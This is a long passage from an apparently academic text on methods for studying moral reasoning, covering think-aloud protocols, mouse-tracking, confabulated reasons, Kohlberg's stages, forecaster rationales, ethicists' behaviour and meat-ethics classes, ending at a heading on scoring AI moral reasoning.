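Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases influenced philosophers' verdicts, but they couldn't tell what any philosopher was thinking while reaching a verdict. To study reasoning as it happens, psychologists ask people to talk while they work on a problem, or record something else during the decision, such as the path of a computer mouse. Most of this research uses puzzles with known answers. Less of it uses moral questions, which carry the added risk that people may sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their answers.

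### The think-aloud method

A *think-aloud protocol* is a record of what a person says when she voices her thoughts while solving a problem. The wording of the instructions matters a lot. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) told people to say everything they were thinking from the moment they saw a question until they answered it. They asked people not to plan or explain their words, but to "act as if you are alone in the room speaking to yourself". Everyone practised first, and people who fell silent for a few seconds got a reminder.

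This is a *concurrent* report. In a *retrospective* report, the person finishes the problem first and then describes what she remembers thinking.

Next, the researcher transcribes the recording and cuts it into segments, usually a phrase or sentence that expresses one idea. Coders then assign each segment to a category. If Ruth had thought aloud about her father's driving, a coder who used Baron's search-inference framework might have produced this:

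| Segment | Code |
|---|---|
| "Two scrapes since Christmas." | Evidence |
| "It's a tight garage, though, so maybe it isn't his eyes." | Inference |
| "I'd be driving him everywhere." | Goal |
| "He could take one of those assessments." | Possibility |

Another coder might call the third segment evidence, because it is a prediction about what would happen. Researchers therefore have two or more people code some of the same records and measure how well they agree. The percentage of matching codes can be misleading. If two coders each say "yes" to 20% of segments at random, they will still agree 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). A common measure, *kappa*, corrects for this:

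kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two coders actually agree on 87% of segments, kappa is 0.19 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.59. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

### When talking changes thinking

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) gives the standard account of what these records can capture. On this account, people can report only what they are attending to, which is held in a short-term memory with room for perhaps four familiar items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can report "315" because she has to hold that number in mind. But she can't say how she gets from 3 + 4 to 7, because she remembers the answer. With enough practice, people can also carry out longer procedures without holding the steps in short-term memory. This may be why a senior doctor can make a good diagnosis but say little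 about how she reached it.

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of report:

- *Level 1.* The person says words that are already in her mind. This should not change her thinking or slow it down.
- *Level 2.* She puts something into words that was not in words before, such as an image. This may slow her down, but she should still go through largely the same steps.
- *Level 3.* She has to select or explain, for example by giving a reason for every move. She now attends to things she would otherwise have ignored, so her thinking may change.

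The experiments they review mostly fit this account. In one, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart and 20 worked in silence. Those who thought aloud took about 50% longer but solved as many problems. In another comparison, seven people who thought aloud while searching for logical proofs explored much the same paths as 64 who worked silently. But people who had to justify each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, found shorter solutions and later did better on a harder version. A follow-up found a similar benefit when people stated their reasons silently, so the benefit seems to come from thinking of reasons rather than from speaking.

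*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) tested the account on 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero, but describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance. Every kind of report tended to slow people down.

This is good evidence that thinking aloud doesn't make people better or worse at a task, but two people can reason differently and get the same score. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) separate two ways a record can mislead. It is *reactive* if talking changes the thinking, and *nonveridical* if it doesn't match the thinking that took place. Comparing scores can reveal reactivity but not nonveridicality. Moral questions have no score, though a researcher could still check whether people who think aloud reach the same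 verdicts as people who don't.

Ng and colleagues found that thinking about reasons makes people more sensitive to moral norms, so an interviewer who asks "why?" after each dilemma may change the answers to the next ones. This effect is a problem for researchers who want to observe ordinary reasoning, but it is useful to those who want to improve it, since asking for reasons takes almost no effort.

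Retrospective reports have further problems. If the task was short and the question comes immediately, much of the thinking may still be in short-term memory. After a long series of similar problems, people confuse one with another. If the researcher then asks a general question, such as "How did you do these?", they may answer with a theory of how one ought to do them. Leading questions are also risky. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Ruth considered her own free time. Here are three ways to find out, from weakest to strongest:

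1. The researcher asks, "Did you think about your free time?", and Ruth says yes.
2. The researcher asks, "Did you think about anyone's interests, and if so, whose?", and Ruth says, "Mine."
3. Ruth says, unprompted and while deciding, "I'd be driving him everywhere."

She could give the first answer without remembering anything, and she can still infer from the second question what the researcher is looking for. The third answer is much harder to explain unless she really had the thought.

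### Do correct answers come from reflection?

Many studies of moral judgement use the Cognitive Reflection Test to decide who is reflective. They assume that people who give the right answers reconsidered their first thought, and that people who give the tempting wrong answers didn't. Byrd and colleagues checked this by listening to people reason aloud through ten verbal riddles. In one riddle, a runner overtakes whoever was second, and people have to say which position the runner is now in. Many say first, but the answer is second.

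The first study had 99 participants on a university campus, 47 of whom thought aloud, and the second had 102 people who thought aloud online. An answer counted as reflective if the person reconsidered their first response or gave a reason for or against any response.

| Answer | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with reflection | 80.2% | 68.5% |
| Correct, without reflection | 19.8% | 31.5% |
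| Tempting and wrong, without reflection | 71.5% | 75.8% |
| Tempting and wrong, with reflection | 28.5% | 24.2% |

The percentages are shares of the correct answers and of the tempting wrong ones. The usual scoring is therefore right most of the time, but it mislabels between a fifth and a third of each kind of answer. Szaszi and colleagues found more exceptions in an earlier think-aloud study of the mathematical version, where 77% of correct responses began with the correct answer and 39% of the tempting wrong ones involved reflection. But the two studies used different standards. If someone immediately says "second, because I take her place", Byrd and colleagues would call her reflective because she gave a reason, while Szaszi and colleagues would count her as having started with the correct answer.

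Few people seem to have reached the right answer by catching themselves in a mistake. After each riddle, the researchers asked whether the tempting answer had crossed the person's mind. The more often people said yes, the more wrong answers and the fewer right ones they gave. Byrd and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They also write that correct answers came after the tempting ones, but their data fit that description less well. Ericsson and Simon rank this kind of question as the weakest, and people who got a riddle right may not have wanted to admit that they nearly fell for it.

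Some people didn't need to reflect because they already knew the riddles. In 27% of the recordings in the first study and 17% in the second, people mentioned having seen at least one riddle before, and they did much better than the rest. Agreement between coders was also far from perfect in the first study, with a kappa of 0.59 for whether people reconsidered and 0.43 for whether they gave a reason. In the second, the lead author coded everything alone, so agreement couldn't be measured. Thinking aloud made no detectable difference to scores in the first study, but the second had no silent group for comparison.

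These exceptions weaken the evidence for the reported links between reflection and moral judgement. If many high scorers got the answers by intuition or from memory, a correlation between their scores and their leniency is partly due to something other than reflection, such as mathematical skill.

### Nearly 5,000 spoken searches

The classic think-aloud studies often had only a handful of participants, because coding takes a long time. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, where the player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. A voice detector prompted people who went quiet, but about a fifth of the recordings still contained nothing relevant. After these and some other exclusions, 4,947 records remained.

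Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a *search graph*, a diagram of the positions the player considered. Suppose the numbers are 3, 4, 5 and 9, and the player says, "9 plus 5 is 14, plus 4 is 18, no. Can I make 8? 9 minus 5 is 4, plus 4 is 8, times 3." One branch of the graph would run from the starting numbers through 14 to 18 and stop. Another would run through 9 − 5 and 4 + 4 to 24. A link backwards from 24 would mark 8 as a *subgoal*, a number the player wanted to make because it would lead to the answer. A program then checked each graph for errors, such as wrong sums, and had the model correct them up to five times.

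To test the coding, two of the researchers coded 50 records by hand, and seven language models coded the same ones. They measured disagreement as roughly the number of changes needed to turn one graph into another, adjusted for the graphs' size. Every model agreed with the two researchers significantly less than the researchers agreed with each other, but the best models came close, and their graphs usually looked sensible. The researchers took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code the 50 records. At that rate, the full set would take 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model, coded the full set in under two hours for $74. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the gap has probably narrowed.

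Another 60 people played without being told to talk. They solved 53% of their problems, while the talkers solved 49% of the same problems. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). The talkers were about seven seconds slower, and both groups found the same problems hard. These results are mostly reassuring, but the silent group was too small to rule out that talking slightly reduced accuracy.

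The records also show why some people failed. People solved only 20% of the problems that require division, compared with 59% of the others. Of those who failed a division problem, 47% never tried dividing anything. Ruth makes the same kind of mistake if she never thinks of the neighbour's van. Wrong answers alone don't distinguish people who overlooked division from people who tried it and got lost, and the two groups probably need different help. Working backwards seemed to help. People succeeded in 65% of the problems where they set one subgoal and 53% of those where they set none, but this pattern was weaker or disappeared when two other models did the coding.

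Arithmetic suits this method because every step is a definite operation, but the graphs still had no place for a remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here." A moral problem would produce many more remarks like that, and a program could not check a coder's graph by checking its arithmetic. Researchers have also used this kind of analysis to compare 1,346 human records with the reasoning of AI models.

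### Talking through moral problems

*Using Discourse Processing Methods To Study Moral Thinking* (Narvaez, 1999) describes one of the few think-aloud studies on moral material. Graduate students in philosophy and political science, whom Narvaez treats as experts, and a group of undergraduates read two stories that contained moral arguments and said whatever came to mind. Coders sorted the remarks into types, such as explanations, predictions, evaluations ("That's a good attitude") and points where the story didn't make sense to the reader. The graduate students made more remarks of all these types than the undergraduates did.

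Narvaez concludes that moral expertise resembles expertise in other fields, where skilled readers also explain and question more. But the graduate students talked more overall, and they had spent years learning to comment on texts. They also had only to understand someone else's dilemma, while Ruth has to work out the options and choose one, which may call for different skills.

More often, researchers ask people for their reasons after those people have judged a case. *Moral dilemmas in females* sorted the reasons that girls, adolescents and women gave in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Among the women, 57% of answers came with purely "cognitive" reasons, such as the number of lives saved, and 8% with purely emotional ones. If reasoning led to utilitarian conclusions, most of the cognitive reasons should have accompanied utilitarian answers. Among the girls 70% did,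 but among the women only 32% did. This fits Kahane's point that people can reason their way to either a utilitarian or a non-utilitarian conclusion.

In *Moral Reasoning About Human Welfare in Adolescents and Adults*, Dahl, Gingo and colleagues (2018) interviewed 288 adolescents and adults about the trolley cases in one study and 144 college students in another. Participants mentioned the number of lives, but also the rights of the person who would die and who was responsible for the danger. Many were torn, and according to an article from the lead author's university, UC Santa Cruz's *Moral decision making is rife with internal conflict, say developmental psychologists*, they found even the switch case extremely hard and said they would feel horrible whatever they did.

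People raised the same competing considerations in the switch case and in the case that involves pushing a man. This is hard to reconcile with a simple dual-process account, in which people count lives in the first case and react with their gut in the second. Dahl also suggests that a morally developed person needn't have a coherent set of beliefs. This conflicts with reflective equilibrium as an end state. The interviews show that thoughtful people leave tensions between their beliefs unresolved, but they can't settle the matter, because a defender of coherence could say that these people haven't finished thinking.

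The interviews also can't show that the considerations people mentioned produced their judgements. Asking people for reasons elicits a Level 3 report, and most people can think of something to say about the value of life, whether or not it influenced their judgement.

### Following the mouse

Mouse-tracking avoids this problem because participants don't have to explain anything. The participant clicks a button at the bottom of the screen, and the two answers appear in the upper corners. The computer records the path of the mouse as she moves it to one of them. If she heads for one answer and then swerves to the other, she has probably changed her mind. Researchers had already seen such swerves when people chose between gambles.

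Koop (2013), in *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions*, used this to test a version of the dual-process model in which an emotional reaction comes first and deliberation sometimes overrides it. In "personal" dilemmas, such as those about pushing a man to his death, people who choose the sacrifice should therefore start towards refusing and then turn back. In "impersonal" dilemmas, where the harm is less direct, they shouldn't. The table gives the average number of times the mouse crossed the middle of the screen, for 91 students in the first experiment and 96 in the second:

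| | First experiment, chose sacrifice | First experiment, refused | Second experiment, chose sacrifice | Second experiment, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal dilemmas | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.31 | 1.57 |
| Impersonal dilemmas | 1.07 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 1.52 |

The model predicts the most crossings for people who chose the sacrifice in personal dilemmas, but in both experiments they had the fewest. In the first, none of the differences between these groups was significant. In the second, people crossed the middle significantly more often when they refused, though the difference mostly disappeared when Koop removed a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone chose the sacrifice. Poor measurement can't fully explain these results, since in the first experiment people wavered more on dilemmas they later rated as difficult.

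People read the story before the tracking began, so the tracking could have missed a gut reaction that they overruled before touching the mouse. Koop held back the final options until they clicked, but readers of one story, about a damaged submarine, already knew by then that opening a hatch would save the crew and crush an unconscious man. Still, Bago and De Neys found by a different method that most people whose final answer was utilitarian had given that answer from the start. Together, the two results make it doubtful that people usually react emotionally first and then overrule that reaction by reasoning. Emotion may still matter, since emotion and reasoning could influence a decision at the same time.

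### Invented reasons

The main objection to verbal reports is that people make up reasons without knowing it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In other experiments, people were no better than outside observers at identifying what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on common beliefs about what affects a choice.

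Ericsson and Simon reply that the shoppers had never attended to the position, so they had nothing to remember and could only guess. On this view, the finding undermines people's answers to "What caused you to do that?", but not their reports of what was going through their minds. If someone had asked careless Ruth why she wanted her father to take a driving assessment, she might well have pointed to the scrapes. A recording of her thinking aloud might have included "That poor cyclist." But the recording would still have missed any influence she never noticed, so an accurate record can leave out something important.

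Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, tested whether people can explain their own moral judgements. About 5,000 visitors to a website judged trolley cases. 89% thought it permissible for a passenger to turn a train towards one person to save five, but only 11% thought it permissible for a bystander to push a man in front of the train. The researchers then asked people who had judged the two cases differently to explain why. They accepted any factual difference between the cases as a sufficient explanation, but 70% of the 330 usable explanations were still insufficient. Some people wrote that it was a gut feeling. Others appealed to the number of lives in one case and to the wrongness of killing in the other, without saying why the same principle didn't apply to both.

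A second pair of cases was more closely matched. In both, a man could throw a switch that would save five people but kill one. The only important difference was whether the death was a means of stopping the train or a side effect. Of 23 people who judged the cases differently, 20 could not identify this difference.

These figures probably overstate the failure. The researchers discarded 267 of the 597 explanations for the first pair because they were blank or added an assumption, for example that a man's body couldn't stop a train. But people who doubted the story may have judged the two cases differently because of that doubt. If every discarded explanation had been a genuine reason, 61% of people could have explained their judgments, not 30%. For the stricter pair, the researchers discarded 45 of 68 explanations.

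The results also conflict less with Dahl and colleagues' interviews than they seem to. "Killing is wrong" is a reason against pushing the man, so an interviewer could reasonably count it as consistent with that judgement. It fails Hauser and colleagues' test because it is equally a reason against turning the train. People can often give a reason that fits each verdict, but many can't state a principle that explains the whole pattern. This undermines inferences from someone's explanations to her principles. It casts less doubt on her reports of what she considered, because Hauser and colleagues asked for reasons only after people had judged all the cases. Stated principles are still informative. In an experiment with 336 people, Lombrozo (2009) found that those with more consequentialist commitments were more willing to accept action in trolley cases, although the match was imperfect.

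*Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that someone has swapped your answer for another. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested for it in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012) by asking 160 people to rate their agreement with statements about moral principles and current issues. The researchers then used a trick with the paper to reverse the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings in place, so that someone who had agreed that an act was wrong now seemed to have agreed that it was acceptable. When people went over their answers with the researchers, 69% missed at least one of the two changes. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

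Some of them may have had no firm opinion, or have assumed that they misread the statement the first time. But the arguments they gave can't have produced their original ratings. So even a perfect fit between an explanation and an answer is weak evidence that the explanation led to the answer. This is a serious problem for interviews, where a good fit is often the main evidence. Records of people thinking aloud before they answer are less vulnerable, because the trick changes an answer that already exists. But even these records could include invented reasons, if a person settles on a verdict early and spends the rest of the time defending it.

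A reason invented after a decision may still be a good one. If Ruth thinks of the scrapes only after she has decided, they are just as much evidence about her father's eyesight. To find out whether they matter to her, a researcher would have to tell her about the neighbour's van and see whether she still wants the assessment.

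## Observing reasoners over years and at work

A think-aloud recording covers a few minutes of one person's thinking. Researchers have to observe people for longer to find out whether moral reasoning improves with age, or whether people who reason carefully also behave better. Some have interviewed the same people over twenty years. Others have studied people who make difficult judgements for a living, or looked at how students behave in the canteen after a class.

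### Kohlberg's stages

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that moral reasoning develops through six stages. Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, a textbook chapter, places this work in the tradition of Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops. Kohlberg defined each stage by the kind of reason a person gives. Here is how someone at each stage might argue that Ruth should ask her father to take a driving assessment:

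| Stage | What counts as a reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment | She'll get into trouble if he hits someone |
| 2 | Self-interest and fair exchange | He would do the same for her |
| 3 | Being good in other people's eyes | A caring daughter would ask |
| 4 | Law and social order | Drivers have to be fit, and the roads depend on people obeying that rule |
| 5 | Rights and a social contract | Any fair set of traffic laws would protect the people he might hit |
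| 6 | Universal principles | She could accept the request in anyone's position, including his |

*Relationships Between Personality Needs and Moral Development in College Students* (Mann, 1979) summarises Kohlberg's theory as claiming that people go through the stages of moral development in an irreversible sequence, and that their progress depends more on intellectual development than on personality. These claims are empirical, but Kohlberg also meant the stages as an ideal. He thought each stage was better than the one before because it could settle conflicts that the earlier one couldn't. For example, a woman at stage 3 may want to be both a loyal daughter and a considerate neighbour, but have no way to choose when the two conflict. Stage 6 requires a principle that she could accept whoever she turned out to be, which is close to Rawls's veil of ignorance.

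Kohlberg used an interview to measure people's stages of moral reasoning. In his best-known dilemma, Heinz's wife is dying, and he can't afford the only drug that might save her because the chemist charges ten times what it costs to make. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal the drug, then keeps asking why. Scorers compare each reason with examples in a manual and ignore the verdict, so people can reach stage 4 by arguing either for or against the theft. The scoring is therefore a process criterion, although asking "why?" may change how people think.

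*A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, 1983) followed 58 boys for twenty years, interviewing them every three or four years. The boys were 10, 13 or 16 at the start. None of them skipped a stage, and they dropped to a lower stage between consecutive interviews in about one case in twenty, no more than scoring errors would produce. Stage 4 reasoning was absent at age 10 but made up about 60% of the men's reasoning at 36. Stage 5 first appeared in their early twenties and never made up more than about a tenth of their reasoning. Nobody clearly reached stage 6, and Kohlberg dropped it from the scoring manual.

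This is good evidence that the stages come in order, because the study tracked the same people. A study that compares children of different ages at one time can't rule out that the older ones grew up differently. However, Kohlberg and his colleagues rewrote the scoring manual along the way. An earlier analysis had found that some of the students slipped back at college, from stage 4 to a relativism that looked like stage 2, and they decided that the scoring was at fault. They built the new version from a few of the interviews and used it to score the others, which limits the circularity, but they already knew what sort of result would fit the theory.

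A fixed order also doesn't show that the later stages are better. Kohlberg needed a philosophical argument for that, and critics answered that his top stages describe one tradition of moral thought, not the end point of all of them. In 1985 John Snarey reviewed studies from 27 countries and found the early stages nearly everywhere, but no stage 5 reasoning in traditional village societies. It seems at least as likely that stage 5 partly reflects the habits of university-educated people as that villagers reason less well about morality.

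The psychologist Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected that he had built the scheme on interviews with boys. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), she argued that it gives higher scores to reasoning about justice and rights, while women more often reason about care and relationships, which scorers using the manual tend to place at stage 3. Lawrence Walker replied in 1984 with a review that found no sex difference in most comparisons. Where men scored higher, they usually also had more education or better jobs. In 2000 Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde pooled 113 studies and found that women used care reasoning more, but only by 0.28 standard deviations, so the average woman scored above about 61% of men.

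The evidence therefore offers little support for the charge that Kohlberg's interview gives women lower scores than men. It doesn't answer Gilligan's other complaint, that the scoring underrates care, because it could underrate care equally in both sexes.

### Noticing, judging, wanting and doing

James Rest, another American psychologist, thought that judgement was only one of four things a person needs to act well. Ruth has to notice that her father's driving raises a moral question, judge what she ought to do, want to do it more than she wants her evenings free, and carry it through when he gets angry. Kohlberg's interview tests only judgement, because the interviewer has already pointed out the problem and the interviewee doesn't have to act on it.

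Rest also designed a quicker test of judgement, the *Defining Issues Test*. People read six dilemmas, each with twelve considerations that might bear on it, and rank the four most important. The top choice earns 4 points, the next 3, then 2 and 1, for a total of 60 points across the six dilemmas. The main score is the percentage of points given to considerations from the top stages, so someone who gives them 24 points scores 40%. A few of the items sound impressive but are meaningless, to catch people who choose by style.

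An interview can penalise people who reason well but explain themselves badly. The test avoids this, but it measures which reasons people recognise as good, and recognising a good reason is easier than thinking of one. Careless Ruth could rank everyone's right to safety first on the form and still act on whatever she had read in the newspaper.

### What accurate forecasters do

Forecasts can be checked against what happens, whereas research on moral development has no independent measure of who got the answer right. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) began with a simpler task than forecasting. They showed 183 people a scatter of objects for four seconds at a time, as many times as each person wanted. Participants then said which type of object was most common and gave a range that they were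 80% sure contained the total number of objects. They picked the right type 72% of the time, but their ranges contained the true total only 52% of the time.

People who more strongly endorsed actively open-minded thinking, Baron's standard of fair and sufficient search, looked more often and did better on both questions. The effect was small, with open-mindedness alone explaining about 3% of the variation in picking the right type and 8% of the variation in the ranges. It disappeared when the researchers gave another 220 people a fixed number of looks, so the open-minded people had apparently done better by gathering more information, not by using it better. But nobody had a favourite answer before seeing the objects, so the task couldn't test whether open-minded people are fairer to evidence against their own view, which is the part Baron cares about most.

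Haran and colleagues then had 200 people predict the winners of ten American football games from a past season. Before each prediction, people could click to read up to ten facts about the teams, but they read only two on average. More open-minded people read more and did better on the six games that the favourite won, with open-mindedness explaining about 4% of the variation. In the other four games, the facts favoured the losing team, and people who had read more did much worse (a correlation of −0.50). Four upsets in ten games is normal for that league, and a forecaster can't know beforehand which games they will be. The results for the six games that the favourite won therefore exaggerate the benefit of reading more.

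A questionnaire only measures what people think of open-mindedness. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) studied the explanations people wrote for their forecasts in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another used a *comparison class*, a set of similar cases that shows how often such an event happens, and noted that the last such launch had been in 2017.

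Software scored each explanation for comparison classes and for *dialectical complexity*, which means weighing conflicting views. Roughly speaking, explanations that do this contain more "howevers", while one-sided explanations contain more "moreovers". The researchers correlated each person's average scores with accuracy. One dataset came from 485 paid online forecasters in 2019, and the other contained 1,948 yearly records from a tournament that ran from 2010 to 2015.

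| Feature of the explanation | Correlation with accuracy, 2019 | Correlation with accuracy, 2010–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words, such as "perhaps" | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The largest of these correlations accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Length explains part of the link between the features and accuracy, because people who wrote more scored higher on both main features (correlations above 0.7) and were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.12 in 2019). If the correlation with length were exactly 0.7, comparison classes would still have a correlation of about 0.14 with accuracy among people who wrote equally long explanations. So the features seem to matter, but their link to accuracy is too weak to identify a good forecaster from a single paragraph.

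In the earlier tournament, the organisers randomly assigned some people to training and some to teams. Training and teamwork each made forecasts more accurate and led people to use more comparison classes and weigh more opposing views. This suggests more strongly than the correlations do that these habits improve accuracy, although training and teamwork could also have helped in other ways.

In the fourth year, the organisers tried something closer to a pure process criterion. They told some trained forecasters that they would judge them on how well their explanations followed the training guidelines, and not on accuracy. These are the results for the forecasters who wrote enough for Karvetski and colleagues to analyse, with accuracy in standard deviations above the average:

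| | Average words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, trained | 46 | 0.01 |
| Individuals, trained and judged on process | 62 | 0.00 |
| Teams, trained | 54 | 0.21 |
| Teams, trained and judged on process | 73 | 0.18 |

In a regression over all four years, this kind of accountability showed a small benefit of 0.04, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for teamwork. But accountability increased the use of comparison classes about as much as training did, even after controlling for length. Apparently, people who know what the graders want can provide it without forecasting much better.

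Forecasters were also poor judges of their own methods. When they ticked a box to say whether they had used a comparison class, their answers correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, while the software's scores correlated with it at 0.33. The software was far from perfect, since its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.52.

Ruth could use a comparison class for the factual half of her question, for instance by finding out how many 81-year-old drivers with two recent scrapes fail an assessment. Weighing opposing views seems just as useful for the moral half, though the evidence that it improves answers comes entirely from questions like the one about the missile.

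### Do ethicists behave better?

Researchers can also study moral reasoning by checking whether people who think about ethics for a living behave better than others. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, describe four possibilities. Moral reflection might improve people's conduct, change neither their conduct nor their opinions, supply excuses for what they were going to do anyway, or lead them to moral truths that they then fail to act on.

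Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, bring together 18 measures, which range from voting records to whether people at conferences let the door slam during a talk. These four are typical of the rest, apart from the low figure for charity:

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied to an email apparently from a student | 62% | 59% | 58% |
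| Ate the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Registered as organ donors | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Say they gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |

The measure least favourable to ethicists was missing library books. Of the books that were off the shelf, 8.5% of those on ethics were missing, compared with 5.7% of comparable books on other philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Rust combined about 18,000 observations from 17 of the measures and found that norms were broken in 20.8% of the observations of ethicists and 21.1% of those of other philosophers. A repeat of one of their surveys with 417 professors in German-speaking countries gave similar results, except that the ethicists there were more likely to be vegetarian.

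In the American survey, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors. Yet ethicists were about as likely as other philosophers to have eaten it the night before. This fits the last of the four possibilities best. Reflection may still have had a large effect on a few people, since 27% of ethicists said they ate no mammal meat in a normal week, compared with 20% of other philosophers and 14% of other professors.

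Some of these figures come from professors' reports about themselves, which are not very reliable. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of students' emails answered 64.3% of those the researchers sent. The charity figures have the same weakness. Other philosophers reported giving the least, but they were the only group detectably more likely to return the survey when $10 would be donated to charity for each one returned.

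Selection is a bigger problem. If people tend to go into ethics because their own conduct worries them, years of reflection could have improved their behaviour a lot and still left it only average. Most of the measures, such as whether people slam doors during talks, also involve no difficult moral question. In Rest's terms, these studies mainly test motivation and follow-through, where better judgement would help least. They are good evidence that expertise in moral argument doesn't carry over into everyday good behaviour. They are weaker evidence about whether ethicists would handle Ruth's decision better than she does, although the order in which cases are presented affects philosophers' judgements too, which gives some reason to doubt that they would.

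### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Researchers can deal with selection by deciding who reflects. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, did this with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. About half read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, then discussed it for 50 minutes. The others did the same with an article on giving to charity. The researchers later obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Cokelet and Singer expected the first group to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

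Schwitzgebel was wrong. In the group that discussed meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the charity group it stayed at 52%. In the meat group, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity group.

The researchers had also given every student a $10 restaurant voucher, but found that the class had no effect on how students used it. In both groups, only 10% of the students who used the voucher bought a meal without meat. This doesn't conflict much with the receipts. If the class had changed the odds of choosing meat by the same factor as in the larger purchases, that 10% would have risen to only about 12.5%, a difference too small to detect with 373 vouchers.

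A more serious worry is that all the instructors of the meat sessions were vegetarians, and many of their students had watched an optional film with footage from factory farms. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a study in which the instructors had varied diets and only about half of the sessions included the film. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no detectable difference. Opinions also shifted among students whose instructors had said that they themselves ate meat. The share of larger purchases with meat fell from 51% to 42% among students who took the classes and stayed constant among those who didn't. The purchase data came from only 113 of the students in the classes, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

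The effect may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante in which economics students heard a talk on meat, health and the climate. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. A fading effect would help explain why students changed while professors, who first heard the arguments long ago, behave like everyone else.

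These experiments show that teaching can change what people do, which the studies of professors gave little reason to expect. They don't show that reasoning caused the change. In *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025), 72.7% of participants chose a vegetarian or vegan meal after a video about the environment, compared with 29.4% after an unrelated video, even though nobody had led them through an argument. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers could give some classes a strong argument and others a weak argument for the same conclusion, then compare how much meat the students buy.

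Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that the typical North American should eat less factory-farmed meat. That agreement gave them a rough standard of correctness, but it is only among people who chose to write about the subject. Someone who rejects the consensus could conclude from the same receipts that a class had persuaded students to avoid food there was nothing wrong with eating.

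### Agreeing in groups of three

People often settle moral questions by talking to each other, and on a contractualist view their agreement is part of what makes an answer right. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, studied such discussions with live audiences in two countries, 3,288 people in one experiment and 582 in the other. People first judged alone how acceptable a controversial action was, then discussed their opinions in groups of three and tried to agree on a rating.

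Groups that reached agreement often included someone who was highly confident in a moderate opinion. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays" and think they acted as mediators. Suppose one person is certain that it is acceptable for Ruth to take her father's keys, another is certain that it is not, and a third is certain that there are good arguments on both sides. The third person can concede something to each of the others without giving up her own view, which may help her bring them together.

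But people formed their own groups, so confident moderates may not have caused the agreement. The moderates also had less distance to move than anyone else. Randomly assigning confident moderates to some groups and not others would test this better.

Even if confident moderates do help groups to agree, the agreed rating could be wrong. They had the most influence on it, and a person's confidence is not a reason to accept her view. A contractualist who wants people to agree as equals should worry about this influence for the same reason she worries about bargaining power. Some agreements may also not last after the discussion ends. In another experiment, groups of four or five people judged moral dilemmas face to face, and were more willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good than their members had been when judging alone beforehand. When the members judged the dilemmas alone again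 afterwards, they were less willing than the group had been. Researchers who treat consensus as a sign of good reasoning could at least ask each person in private, a week later, whether she still accepts the group's decision.

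## Scoring the moral reasoning of AI systems against human standards

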